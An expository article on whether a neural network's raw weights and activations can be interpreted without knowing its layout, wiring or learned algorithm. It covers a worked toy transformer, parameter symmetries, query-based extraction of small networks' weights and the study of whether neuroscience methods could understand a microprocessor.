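# Can a neural network's raw internal state be interpreted without knowing its structure?

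## What raw internal state is and which kinds of structure can be missing

An artificial neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them many times with a few fixed non-linear steps in between, and returns another list of numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the multipliers a little at a time until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Nobody chooses the individual values. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

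Interpretability research tries to explain how a network produces its outputs. Some methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Others start from its raw state, which is the stored weights and the intermediate results of a run, taken as numbers without labels. Anyone with full access to the network can read all of these numbers. Whether they can interpret them depends on what else they know and on what counts as an interpretation.

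### A forward pass in 22 numbers

A unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer. The network's architecture specifies the number, kind and order of its layers and the operations they use. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

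Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. In an attention layer, each attention head computes how much weight each token gives to itself and to every earlier token, then copies over a mixture of their information in those proportions. An MLP layer consists of ordinary units and processes each token separately.

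A toy transformer makes this concrete. Its vocabulary has two words, "not" and "good". It has two numbers per token in the residual stream, one attention head, two MLP units and one output, a score meant to be positive for praise and negative for criticism. Its weights are invented, to keep the sums easy. For the input "not good", the calculation at the token "good" goes like this:

| Step | Weights | Resulting activations |
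|---|---|---|
| Embedding (word to vector) | "not": (1, 0); "good": (0, 2) | stream at "not" (1, 0), at "good" (0, 2) |
| Attention scores | query (0, 0.55); key (1, 0) | query 1.1 at "good"; keys 1 and 0; scores 1.1 and 0 |
| Attention proportions | none | 0.75 for "not", 0.25 for "good" |
| Attention output | value (1, 0); output (4, 0) | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, which adds (3, 0); stream now (3, 2) |
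| MLP units | in: (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | sums 1 and −1; activations 1 and 0 |
| MLP output | out: (0, −4) and (0, 1) | adds (0, −4); stream now (3, −2) |
| Readout | (0, 1) | score −2 |

A token's attention score is the query times that token's key, and the softmax function turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. The MLP units apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With "good" alone as the input, the same weights give a score of +4.

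Real transformers also rescale the stream before each layer, which the toy leaves out, and they are much bigger. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 96 layers. In large models the stream can have tens of thousands of numbers per token, and each MLP layer typically has four times that many units.

### Four kinds of structure an interpreter may lack

On disk, the toy network is a row of 22 numbers:

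1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0.55, 1, 0, 1, 0, 4, 0, 1, −1, −1, 1, 0, −4, 0, 1, 0, 1

Running the network requires its layout (which number belongs to which position in which matrix) and its wiring (which units feed which others, and through which operations). Layout and wiring count as one kind of structure here because the network can't run without both. In practice, the layout comes with the file. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* documents a common format for weights. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, the header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and the rest is one unbroken run of bytes. In the file for GPT-2, an older and smaller OpenAI model with about 137 million stored numbers, Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows an entry named h.10.ln_1.weight, which contains 768 numbers and runs from byte 223,154,176 to byte 223,157,248. Without the header, nothing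 in the file marks where those 3,072 bytes begin or end.

Order matters as much as boundaries. The format stores matrices row by row. If someone reads the toy's MLP output weights (0, −4, 0, 1) column by column, the first unit adds (0, 0) to the stream instead of (0, −4). The network still runs without raising an error, but the score for "not good" comes out at +2, which gives the opposite answer.

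The file doesn't specify the network's wiring, though array names offer hints about it. It contains a header and raw number buffers but no executable content, an absence that PyTorch's *Safetensors* lists as a security feature. Separate program code specifies that attention scores go through softmax and MLP sums go through ReLU.

Someone with both the layout and the wiring can feed token 1 and token 2 into the toy and get −2. To tell that this result concerns language, or praise in particular, they also need the link to known inputs and outputs, which here is a vocabulary list that pairs token numbers with words and an explanation of what the score measures. A recording of activations also lacks this link if there is no record of the text that produced them.

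Another kind of structure is the relations among internal states, such as how similar the state after one input is to the state after another. In the toy example, the final stream is (3, −2) for "not good" and (0, 4) for "good". Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives −8, so they point in partly opposite directions. A table of such comparisons over many states contains some information even when nobody knows which coordinate is which. Someone with only one activation vector can't make these comparisons.

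The remaining kind of structure is the variables and operations of the learned algorithm. For the toy model, one might propose that the first number in the stream records a negation, that the second holds an estimate of how favourable the text is, and that the MLP layer lowers the estimate when the negation outweighs it. Neither the 22 numbers nor the code that runs them contains this description.

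Researchers who study models with published weights normally have the layout, the wiring, and the link to inputs and outputs. They can produce as many relations among states as they like by running the model. They are looking for the learned algorithm. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) write in *Visualizing Weights* that observing every weight and activation is easy, and that the hard part is determining what the values represent. They contrast this with neuroscience, where even a full map of which neurons connect to which would only reveal which weights are not zero.

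So "without knowing the structure" covers several different problems, including recovering a lost file header, matching unlabelled recordings to the inputs that produced them, and finding an algorithm in a model whose matrices are all named. The first two have little to do with the third, and success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others.

### What counts as interpreting

The least demanding kind of interpretation identifies what a state carries information about. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses the standard measure, mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the average surprise at the value of X and H(X | Y) is the average surprise left once Y is known. If half of the toy's inputs are "not good" and half are "good", the first number in the final stream is 3 in half the cases and 0 in the other half, and it carries one bit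 about whether "not" occurred.

The network does nothing with that bit here. The readout multiplies the first number by zero, so replacing the 3 with any other value leaves the score at −2. But changing the first number from 3 to 0 earlier, just before the MLP layer, moves the score from −2 to +4. The coordinate carries the same information at both points, but the output depends on it only at the earlier one. A claim about what the network uses a state for is therefore stronger than a claim about what information the state carries, and supporting it requires an intervention like this one or an equivalent argument from the weights.

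The gap also appears in trained networks. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used probes, small models that learn to predict a labelled property from activations. It reports that probes could reliably recover a linguistic property even where the network could not use that property for its task.

Philosophers who write about representation in language models build the distinction into their criteria. Yetman gives the example of a printed map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory. A traveller's route depends on the streets but not the ink, so the map represents only the streets. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria: information, use, and the possibility of error. Suppose the language model BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room"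 as ungrammatical. A natural explanation is that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb, which only makes sense if an activation can stand for "verb" wrongly. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory and does not call them necessary and sufficient.

Stating the algorithm requires knowing still more. Yetman cites the vision scientist David Marr, who observed in 1982 that a fixed representation often allows several algorithms for the same process. The toy network compares two numbers and subtracts heavily only when the first is larger. For "not good", this changes the estimate from 2 just before the MLP layer to −2 afterwards, which also fits the rule "reverse the sign after a negation". A third word, "superb", with the embedding (0, 4), distinguishes the two algorithms. For "not superb", the attention head gives "not" a proportion of 0.90, the stream becomes (3.6, 4), the first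 MLP unit receives a negative sum and stays at zero, and the score is +4.4, so the sign is not reversed.

An interpreter could have labelled both coordinates correctly and shown by intervention that the network uses them, yet still have got "not superb" wrong. Sharkey and colleagues count someone as understanding a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve other practical goals with it. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the more ambitious aim of specifying the computation completely, potentially as explicitly as pseudocode.

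### The comparison with a compiled program

Programmers write source code with named variables, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a long string of numbers that a processor executes. Reverse engineers face a similar problem to ours when they try to work out what a program does from its binary. Voss and colleagues, including Chris Olah, compared a network's weights to compiled instructions. Olah later developed the comparison in full in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), where the parameters are the binary, the architecture is the processor or virtual machine, the activations are the program's memory, and a neuron or a direction in activation space is a variable.

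Olah first uses the comparison with ordinary programs to explain why anyone should look inside a network. The volume of a network's input space grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can understand the network by going through its inputs. Ordinary programs also have huge input spaces, but people can understand them because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description of what the network does on every input.

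Olah's main claim is that an interpreter must first divide a network's activations, which are like a program's memory, into pieces that make sense separately. He concludes that this is arguably the central task of the field. A line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so it has no meaning until both activations do. Reverse engineers have no variable names to go by. Worse, they have to decide where one variable stops and the next begins, because memory is just a long row of positions. Olah ranks this task above finding modules because a program written as one giant function is merely difficult, whereas one whose memory does not divide into coherent variables "seems terrifying". He allows an exception for some special cases, such as attention-only transformers, whose linearity lets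 an interpreter describe the operations in terms of the model's inputs and outputs and skip the variables in between.

The comparison works well for the processor, because an architecture specifies exactly what each number does, as a processor's manual does for each instruction. It works less well for the origin of the binary, because a compiler produced the binary from source code that people wrote, and a trained network has no such source code. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei contrasts AI systems, which are "grown more than they are built", with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to.

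This matters for the step that Olah considers central. He says computer memory usually divides neatly because programmers find tidy layouts easier to think about and hardware handles them more efficiently. Only the hardware reason has a counterpart in networks. Functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately, which makes features more likely to line up with single units, much as a processor that operates on bytes makes programs more likely to group information in bytes. But many neurons still respond to several unrelated things, which researchers often attribute to superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that attention heads and whole layers are no better as natural units.

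More basically, a readable description may not exist. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights that nobody can follow. For them, understanding something depends on describing it compactly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a compact set of rules for Go, and networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did not readily compress below about 100,000 free parameters. Lillicrap and Kording argue that much of what such a network stores is detail about a complicated world, and that detail may have no shorter form.

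Olah would accept much of this. He doesn't expect short explanations, and notes that people do eventually understand compiled operating systems, which aren't compact either. The compression results are evidence against a one-page summary, but much weaker evidence against a long description in separate parts, which is how anyone understands an operating system. They don't settle whether a trained network has such parts. We know in advance that a binary does, because a programmer declared its variables, but for a network this is a hypothesis. A network's parts may also be unlike anything a programmer would write. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers recognised only afterwards. A reverse engineer in doubt about a binary can sometimes get the source code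 and compare. A trained network has no equivalent, so researchers can only test a proposed interpretation on the network itself.

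## Why the same computation can be stored as different numbers

Suppose a file without a header holds the weights of a single layer, stored as the numbers 1 to 12 in order. They could fill a matrix with 3 rows and 4 columns, which takes four inputs and returns three outputs. They could also fill a 4×3 matrix, which takes three inputs and returns four outputs, or a 2×6 matrix, which takes six and returns two. When every input is 1, each output is the sum of a row, so filling these matrices row by row gives (10, 26, 42), (6, 15, 24, 33) and (21, 57). Knowing the shape is not enough to determine the function, because filling the 3×4 matrix column by column gives (22, 26, 30) instead.

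There are many more possibilities when the row contains several matrices. The toy transformer's 22 numbers have 21 gaps between them, and each gap may or may not be a boundary. That gives 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways to divide the row, not counting the possible shapes of each piece.

A wrong layout can be detected because it computes the wrong function. If the input (1, 1, 1, 1) should return (10, 26, 42), only the 3×4 matrix filled row by row fits among the layouts listed above. But even when the layout is fully specified, different weights can compute exactly the same function, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them.

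### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

Two ReLU units can compute the distance between two numbers, because |x1 − x2| = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). The first unit has incoming weights (1, −1), the second has (−1, 1), and both have an outgoing weight of 1. For the input (3, 1), the hidden state is (2, 0) and the output is 2. If we swap the units, then multiply the original first unit's incoming weights by 4 and its outgoing weight by 1/4, the hidden state becomes (0, 8), but the output is still 0 × 1 + 8 × 1/4 = 2.

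| | Original network | Rewritten network |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 4, −4, 1, 0.25 |
| Hidden state for (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 8) |
| Hidden state for (1, 3) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Output for either input | 2 | 2 |

Someone who had learned to read the original network's hidden state would read the rewritten network's backwards. The state (2, 0) occurs in the original when x1 is 2 larger than x2, but in the rewritten network when x2 is 2 larger than x1.

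Zhao, Walters and Yu survey such changes in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). Their strictest definition requires f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x, where f is the network's output, θ is its weights and g is the change. Swapping units meets this definition because the next layer adds up the units' contributions, and a sum doesn't depend on its order. A layer of n units therefore has n! equivalent versions, which is 2 for the example, 3,628,800 for ten units and about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ for a hundred.

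Rescaling works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so the unit's output is also multiplied by 4, and the 1/4 cancels it. A negative factor would not work. Other activation functions allow other changes. With tanh, an S-shaped function for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), one can flip the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights but can't rescale them. Many current language models use gated units, which multiply one weighted sum by a function of another, called the gate. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that rescaling also works in these units if one keeps the gate's weights unchanged, multiplies the other sum's weights by a positive factor and divides the outgoing weights by the same factor.

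ReLU units, however, can't be mixed without changing the output. Suppose we rotate the two sums in the example by 45 degrees before the ReLU and rotate the result back afterwards. The sums are always equal and opposite, (d, −d), and the rotation turns them into (1.41d, 0). After the ReLU and the return rotation, the two units again hold equal and opposite values, so the output is 0 for every input. If there were no activation function between the two matrices, the rotation and its reverse would leave the output unchanged, as would any invertible matrix followed by its inverse.

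### Attention heads and the residual stream

Different query and key weights can produce the same attention scores. The score that token a gives to token b is the dot product of a query, x_a W_Q, and a key, x_b W_K, which equals x_a W_Q W_Kᵀ x_bᵀ. There is no non-linear step between the two weight matrices, so one can insert any invertible matrix G and its inverse between them without changing the score, because W_Q G G⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ. In the toy transformer, queries and keys are single numbers, so G is too. If G = 2, the query at "good" is 2.2 instead of 1.1, the key at "not" is 0.5 instead of 1, and the score is still 1.1. For a head whose queries have 64 numbers, G has 4,096 entries, and almost any choice of them makes G invertible. One can also insert such a pair between the value and output matrices, or reorder whole heads, without changing the result.

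Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, removes most of the freedom to change the coordinates of queries and keys. It groups their coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. A change of coordinates preserves the attention scores only if applying it before these rotations gives the same result as applying it after. *GaugeQuant* (2026) derives that the only rotations that meet this condition are those that turn each pair separately. A head with 64 coordinates therefore has 32 free angles, compared with 2,016 for a general rotation. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients*, one can still scale a head's queries up and its keys down. The value and output matrices keep all their freedom because position encoding isn't applied to them.

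The residual stream has a rotational symmetry. Every layer reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so if someone rotates the stream and adjusts all of these matrices to match, each layer receives the same numbers as before. The embeddings, layers and readout must all share one rotation, as *ARO* (2026) emphasises, because the stream adds their contributions. Turning the toy's stream by 90 degrees changes the final state for "not good" from (3, −2) to (2, 3) and the readout weights from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The score is still −2, but the estimate of how favourable the text is has moved from the second coordinate to the first, with its sign reversed.

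Without normalisation, any invertible matrix could replace the rotation. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows how normalisation before each layer narrows the choice to matrices that preserve length, which are rotations and reflections. RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length. It also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. This step depends on the coordinates, so *QuaRot* (2024) first moves the scales into the neighbouring weight matrices.

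LayerNorm, an older form of normalization, subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling them. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation changes the result. But subtracting the average is a matrix multiplication, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the formula for absorbing it into adjacent layers, which leaves an RMSNorm that allows rotation.

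### What survives

| Change | What it makes arbitrary | What survives it |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | A unit's position | Each unit's activation on every input |
| Scaling a ReLU unit | The size of its activation and of its weights | Which inputs switch it on; ratios among its incoming weights; incoming times outgoing weights |
| Invertible matrix between queries and keys | The numbers in each query and key | Every attention score; the product W_Q W_Kᵀ |
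| Invertible matrix between values and outputs | The numbers in each value vector | Everything the head adds to the stream |
| Rotating the residual stream | Every coordinate of the stream | Lengths, angles and dot products of stream vectors; all values inside the layers |

In the |x1 − x2| example, multiplying the incoming weights of the unit that responds when x1 is larger by its outgoing weight gives (1, −1) in both versions. An interpretation based on such a quantity holds for every equivalent version of the network, unlike one based on the value 8.

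Rotating a set of vectors leaves their dot products unchanged, so it is possible to look for content in a Gram matrix (the table of dot products between every pair of vectors). Scaling individual ReLU units can change the dot products, as it does in the rewritten network. The hidden states for (3, 1) and (1, 3) are equally long in the original network, but in the rewritten one the first is four times as long as the second.

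Some measures of importance fail in the same way. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the output changes as the weight changes. For the outgoing weight of the unit that responds when x1 is larger, the gradient equals the unit's activation, so for the input (3, 1) it is 2 in one version and 8 in the other. *Same Function, Different Gradients* makes the same point about query and key weights, since rescaling them can change how attention heads rank by gradient size without changing the function.

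Researchers can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on a standard version. If they scale each ReLU unit's incoming weights in the example to length 1, and adjust its outgoing weight to keep the output the same, both networks have incoming weights of (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) and outgoing weights of 1.41. Sorting the units by a fixed rule then makes the files identical. Zhao and colleagues describe similar choices in work that compares or averages trained networks. The standard version is no more correct than the others, but using it keeps two interpreters from disagreeing over numerical differences that don't affect what the network computes.

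### Why single coordinates can still be special

A set of coordinate directions is a privileged basis if the architecture or the training process gives those directions a special role. ReLU does this inside an MLP layer because it acts on each unit separately. Olah contrasts this with a word embedding, where singular versus plural, male versus female, and large versus small may each correspond to a direction. Someone could rotate the embedding until these directions became coordinates, but nothing requires them to be.

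The coordinates of the residual stream are unusual in at least one respect, although by this reasoning they should be meaningless. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers certain coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They measured kurtosis, which rises with the share of extreme values in a distribution. If features point in random directions, the entries of a stream vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after they randomly rotated the same vectors.

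The researchers then tested possible causes of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove them. Rotating the trained model's weights changed its loss less than using a different random seed would have, so rounding errors in the forward pass were not the cause. Next they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every layer. It performed as well as the ordinary model, and its stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but heavy tails appeared in the coordinates the layers compute in.

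That left Adam, the training algorithm most developers use. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's past gradients. Because it handles weights one at a time, its result depends on the coordinates used to store them. Elhage and colleagues called their conclusion about Adam provisional and had not tried a different algorithm.

Later evidence mostly supports this. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes an experiment in which someone rotates a network's parameters, trains it and rotates them back. Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler algorithm, produces the same model as it would without the rotation, while Adam produces a different one. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) modified Adam to keep its running estimates in rotated coordinates, which nearly eliminated the outliers. *Understanding Adam Requires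 Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that some random rotations made training with Adam worse, while others did no harm or even helped.

Researchers disagree about whether the outliers do anything useful. *S2D* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that extreme magnitudes are mostly a by-product of optimisation. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers work together with normalisation to rescale other values. The two accounts may be compatible. A very large entry raises the root mean square, so RMSNorm shrinks everything else, but a large component spread over many coordinates would have the same effect. Rescaling might therefore explain why the network has a large component at all, while the Adam optimiser might explain why that component lines up with a coordinate. In either case, the alignment results from how the network was trained,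 and the network would compute the same function without it.

### Recovering weights and architecture from queries

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) shows how to recover nearly everything that the symmetries leave fixed in a small ReLU network, including the number of layers and units. The method works by choosing inputs and observing outputs, without access to the weights.

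A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. At the boundary between two regions, some unit switches on or off. The boundary for a unit in the first layer is flat (a straight line if there are two inputs), and its equation gives the unit's incoming weights up to scale and sign. A later unit's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier unit's boundary, so the bend shows which of the two units comes first, and its size gives the weight between them.

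The algorithm searches along straight lines through input space for points where the slope of the output changes. It fits a flat surface to the boundary around each point, then checks whether the boundary continues along that surface far away. If it does, the boundary belongs to the first layer. The algorithm follows the other boundaries to their bends, works out the next layer's weights and the missing signs, and repeats.

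The proof assumes that neighbouring regions have different linear functions and that the boundaries of any two connected units cross somewhere. If two connected units are never active together, a small change to the weight between them doesn't affect any output, so that weight can't be determined from the network's behaviour. The theorem also excludes a vanishingly small set of special cases, including the |x1 − x2| network. Both of its units switch at the line x1 = x2, so someone counting boundaries would find one unit instead of two.

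ReLU networks with symmetries beyond reordering and scaling are not always rare in practice. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which these extra symmetries become less likely as a network gets wider and more likely as it gets deeper.

Rolnick and Körding tested the method on small networks, including some trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They recovered the first layer in networks with two to four layers. They also recovered the second layer in two-layer networks, though a small fraction of weights sometimes remained unknown. They note that adding noise to the outputs would defeat the method.

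Cryptographers took up the problem in 2020, when Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated it as codebreaking, but almost all later attacks assumed a known architecture. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed that assumption for fully connected ReLU networks. They guess that a layer has one unit, try to continue the recovery, and raise the guess by one each time. If the guess is three units too high, one sign is that the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros.

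This worked on every network they tested. One, trained on MNIST, has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 10 outputs, or about 55,000 parameters. The faster of their two methods needed about 8 million queries and 44 minutes. In tests of the other method on three smaller networks, they supplied the correct signs of the units instead of recovering them.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes such attacks as limited to small or simple networks whose layers do not widen, and to high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit. Shen and colleagues have weakened the point about widening by also recovering a network whose layer widths grow from 40 to 50 to 60. The point about precision seems stronger. In one of their tests, the correct guess for a layer's width stood out because an error term dropped from above 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻¹², but the 16-bit numbers common in large models have only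 about three significant decimal digits.

Other work relaxes different conditions. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) uses only the predicted label, not scores. It recovered networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units, apart from units that were never or almost never active, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) extends extraction to convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image. All of this work is still far from handling language models. The smallest version of GPT-2 has more than 2,000 times as many parameters as the MNIST network with 64 units per layer.

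The newest results for attention are theorems about a stack of attention layers with one head each, no MLP layers and no residual stream (Konda, 2026, *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*). For almost all weights, the input-output function determines the combined product of all the value matrices and, for each layer, the product of the query and key matrices as seen from the input. It never determines the separate query and key matrices. As with ReLU networks, some weights are exceptions. If one layer turns all the tokens into the same vector, the attention scores in later layers have no effect, so no test of behaviour can establish even whether a later score matrix is zero.

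Even when a network's function determines a layer's scores, they may be impossible to measure. Konda considers tokens that differ by a small amount ε. The first layer's scores shift the average output by about ε², but the layer passes on differences of only about ε³. The second layer's scores therefore shift the average by about ε⁶, and the third layer's by about ε¹⁸. With ε = 0.1, the third shift is around 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to change an output of ordinary size in 64-bit arithmetic.

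The number of heads in a multi-head layer can be ambiguous. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that queries identify the heads up to their order if each head works in its own perpendicular subspace. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) describes what remains fixed more generally for a single output at the last token. Heads with the same score matrix are equivalent to a single head, because only the sum of their contributions reaches the output.

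A small network's behaviour largely reveals its layout and wiring, but an attacker who recovers them has only what the owner of the weight file already had.

### Models that read other networks' weights

Another approach is to use a second network to interpret the first. Weight-space learning trains models on the parameters of other networks. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) divides the field into understanding the structure of weight space, representing networks compactly, and generating new weights. According to *WeightCLIP* (2026), early work predicted properties such as a network's accuracy directly from its weights.

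*What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) describes a typical version of the task, in which a model is trained on the weights and known attributes of many networks, then must predict a new network's attributes from its weights alone. The interpreter has to supply the layout and a large labelled collection of networks. The resulting predictions describe the network as a whole, not what a particular unit represents.

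Symmetry makes this harder because a model that reads raw lists of numbers must learn from examples that the two versions of the |x1 − x2| network (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 and −1, 1, 4, −4, 1, 0.25) compute the same function. Some researchers build the symmetry into the reading model, for instance by presenting each network as a graph of connected units, where the order of the units has no meaning. Others run chosen inputs through the network or one of its layers and give the reading model the responses. This literature calls those inputs probes, but they are different from the probes trained on activations. Both versions of the example return 2 for the input (3, 1), so a model that reads the network's outputs doesn't have to learn to ignore reordering or scaling.

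*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) studies when a finite set of such inputs is enough to identify the function a network computes. It also considers reading models that receive the hidden activations along with the final outputs. The symmetries matter again in that case, because the same input gives hidden activations of (2, 0) in one version of the example and (0, 8) in the other.

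## Complete recordings and wiring diagrams: a microprocessor and the fly's visual system

Neuroscientists usually have much less data about a brain than someone with a neural network's weights has about the network. They record a small share of a brain's neurons and have only recently begun to map whole circuits. Many neuroscientists believe that larger recordings will lead to understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested that belief in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a system that could be recorded completely.

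"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" examines the MOS 6502, a processor found in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, tiny electrical switches. A simulator built from this map records the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. It is accurate enough to run the Atari games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

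Engineers already know how the chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers (small stores that hold one byte each). The unit that adds contains one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording had the wiring, the complete activity and the picture on the screen. They asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience could use these data to uncover the registers, gates and instructions.

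### Removing transistors and recording them

In a lesion study, a researcher destroys part of a system and looks at what stops working. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Of these lesions, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped exactly one, and about 1,565 had no effect.

No transistor in the chip is specific to Donkey Kong, because the game is in the program and the transistors carry out general steps that any program can use. But suppose that, of the three programs tested, only Donkey Kong's start-up code adds two numbers that produce a carry at a certain bit. The transistor that handles the carry would then look specific to Donkey Kong, although any other program that needed the same carry would fail without it too. The lesions correctly show which parts matter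 to the three programs, but not what those parts do.

Jonas and Kording next computed tuning curves, which relate one unit's activity to a property of the outside world. They counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the most recent pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The paper displays five of them, and the circuit shows that none is directly related to the brightness of the pixel about to be drawn. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. A probe could have read brightness from these transistors, but its success would have been a poor guide to their role.

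The correlations among transistors were similarly hard to use. Most pairs in a sample of 64 had little or no correlation, yet a model that assumed the transistors act independently badly mispredicted how many of them switched on together. Neural recordings show the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlations. Different regions of the chip also had their own rhythms of average activity, as brain regions do, though on the chip these were by-products of the computation.

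Granger causality analysis of the regional averages revealed some connections. This method tests whether the past of one signal improves the prediction of another, beyond what the second signal's own past allows. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results, and that the instruction decoder affects the status bits. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

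The most successful analysis of activity used all the transistors at once. Jonas and Kording described the transistors' activity as mixtures of six patterns over time, then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real variables of the machine, but finding the clock doesn't show what the chip does at each tick. The researchers also recognised the signals only because they had a labelled list, and they chose six patterns by hand because that number gave the most interpretable result.

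Analysing the wiring also partly succeeded. An algorithm took the transistors around three registers and grouped them by their connections. One group contained the transistors that store state, two others mostly contained inverters, and another controlled the exchange of data between the registers and a shared line. These groups have real functions, although the chip has only one type of transistor, but they don't explain how the chip decodes an instruction or adds two numbers.

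### Would better experiments have worked?

Three games are a narrow set of behaviours, and the simulation covered only their start-up. Jonas and Kording acknowledge this and think lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. Neuro4ML, a course on neuroscience and machine learning, suggests recording and manipulating the transistors while a player tries to move left. It adds that lesioning several elements at once can be more informative. For example, if two parts can substitute for each other, removing either one has no effect, but removing both shows that the system needs at least one of them.

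The study doesn't show that experiments with a player would fail, because the existing simulation was too slow to run one and lacked the hardware for game input. The study also relied on methods that the researchers call "classic", and its dimension reduction could find only linear relations. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the goal as highlighting some deficiencies in the understanding that current techniques produce, which is a more modest claim than saying that no analysis could explain the chip.

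A good hypothesis might have helped even more than a better experiment. Jonas and Kording write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. A one-bit adder with a carry has three inputs, so eight cases are enough to check whether a candidate circuit is an adder. Finding a candidate takes more work, because there are about 7.2 billion ways to choose just three of the chip's transistors. The wiring rules out most of these groups, but researchers can't tell from it that they should look for addition.

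Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests describing the chip's modules one by one, then using the wiring to combine the descriptions into an account that would satisfy an engineer. But this requires knowing the modules, and nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether they form a hierarchy like the chip's. *Neuroscience needs behavior* uses the chip to illustrate how hard it is in general to infer the processes behind behaviour from the hardware that carries them out.

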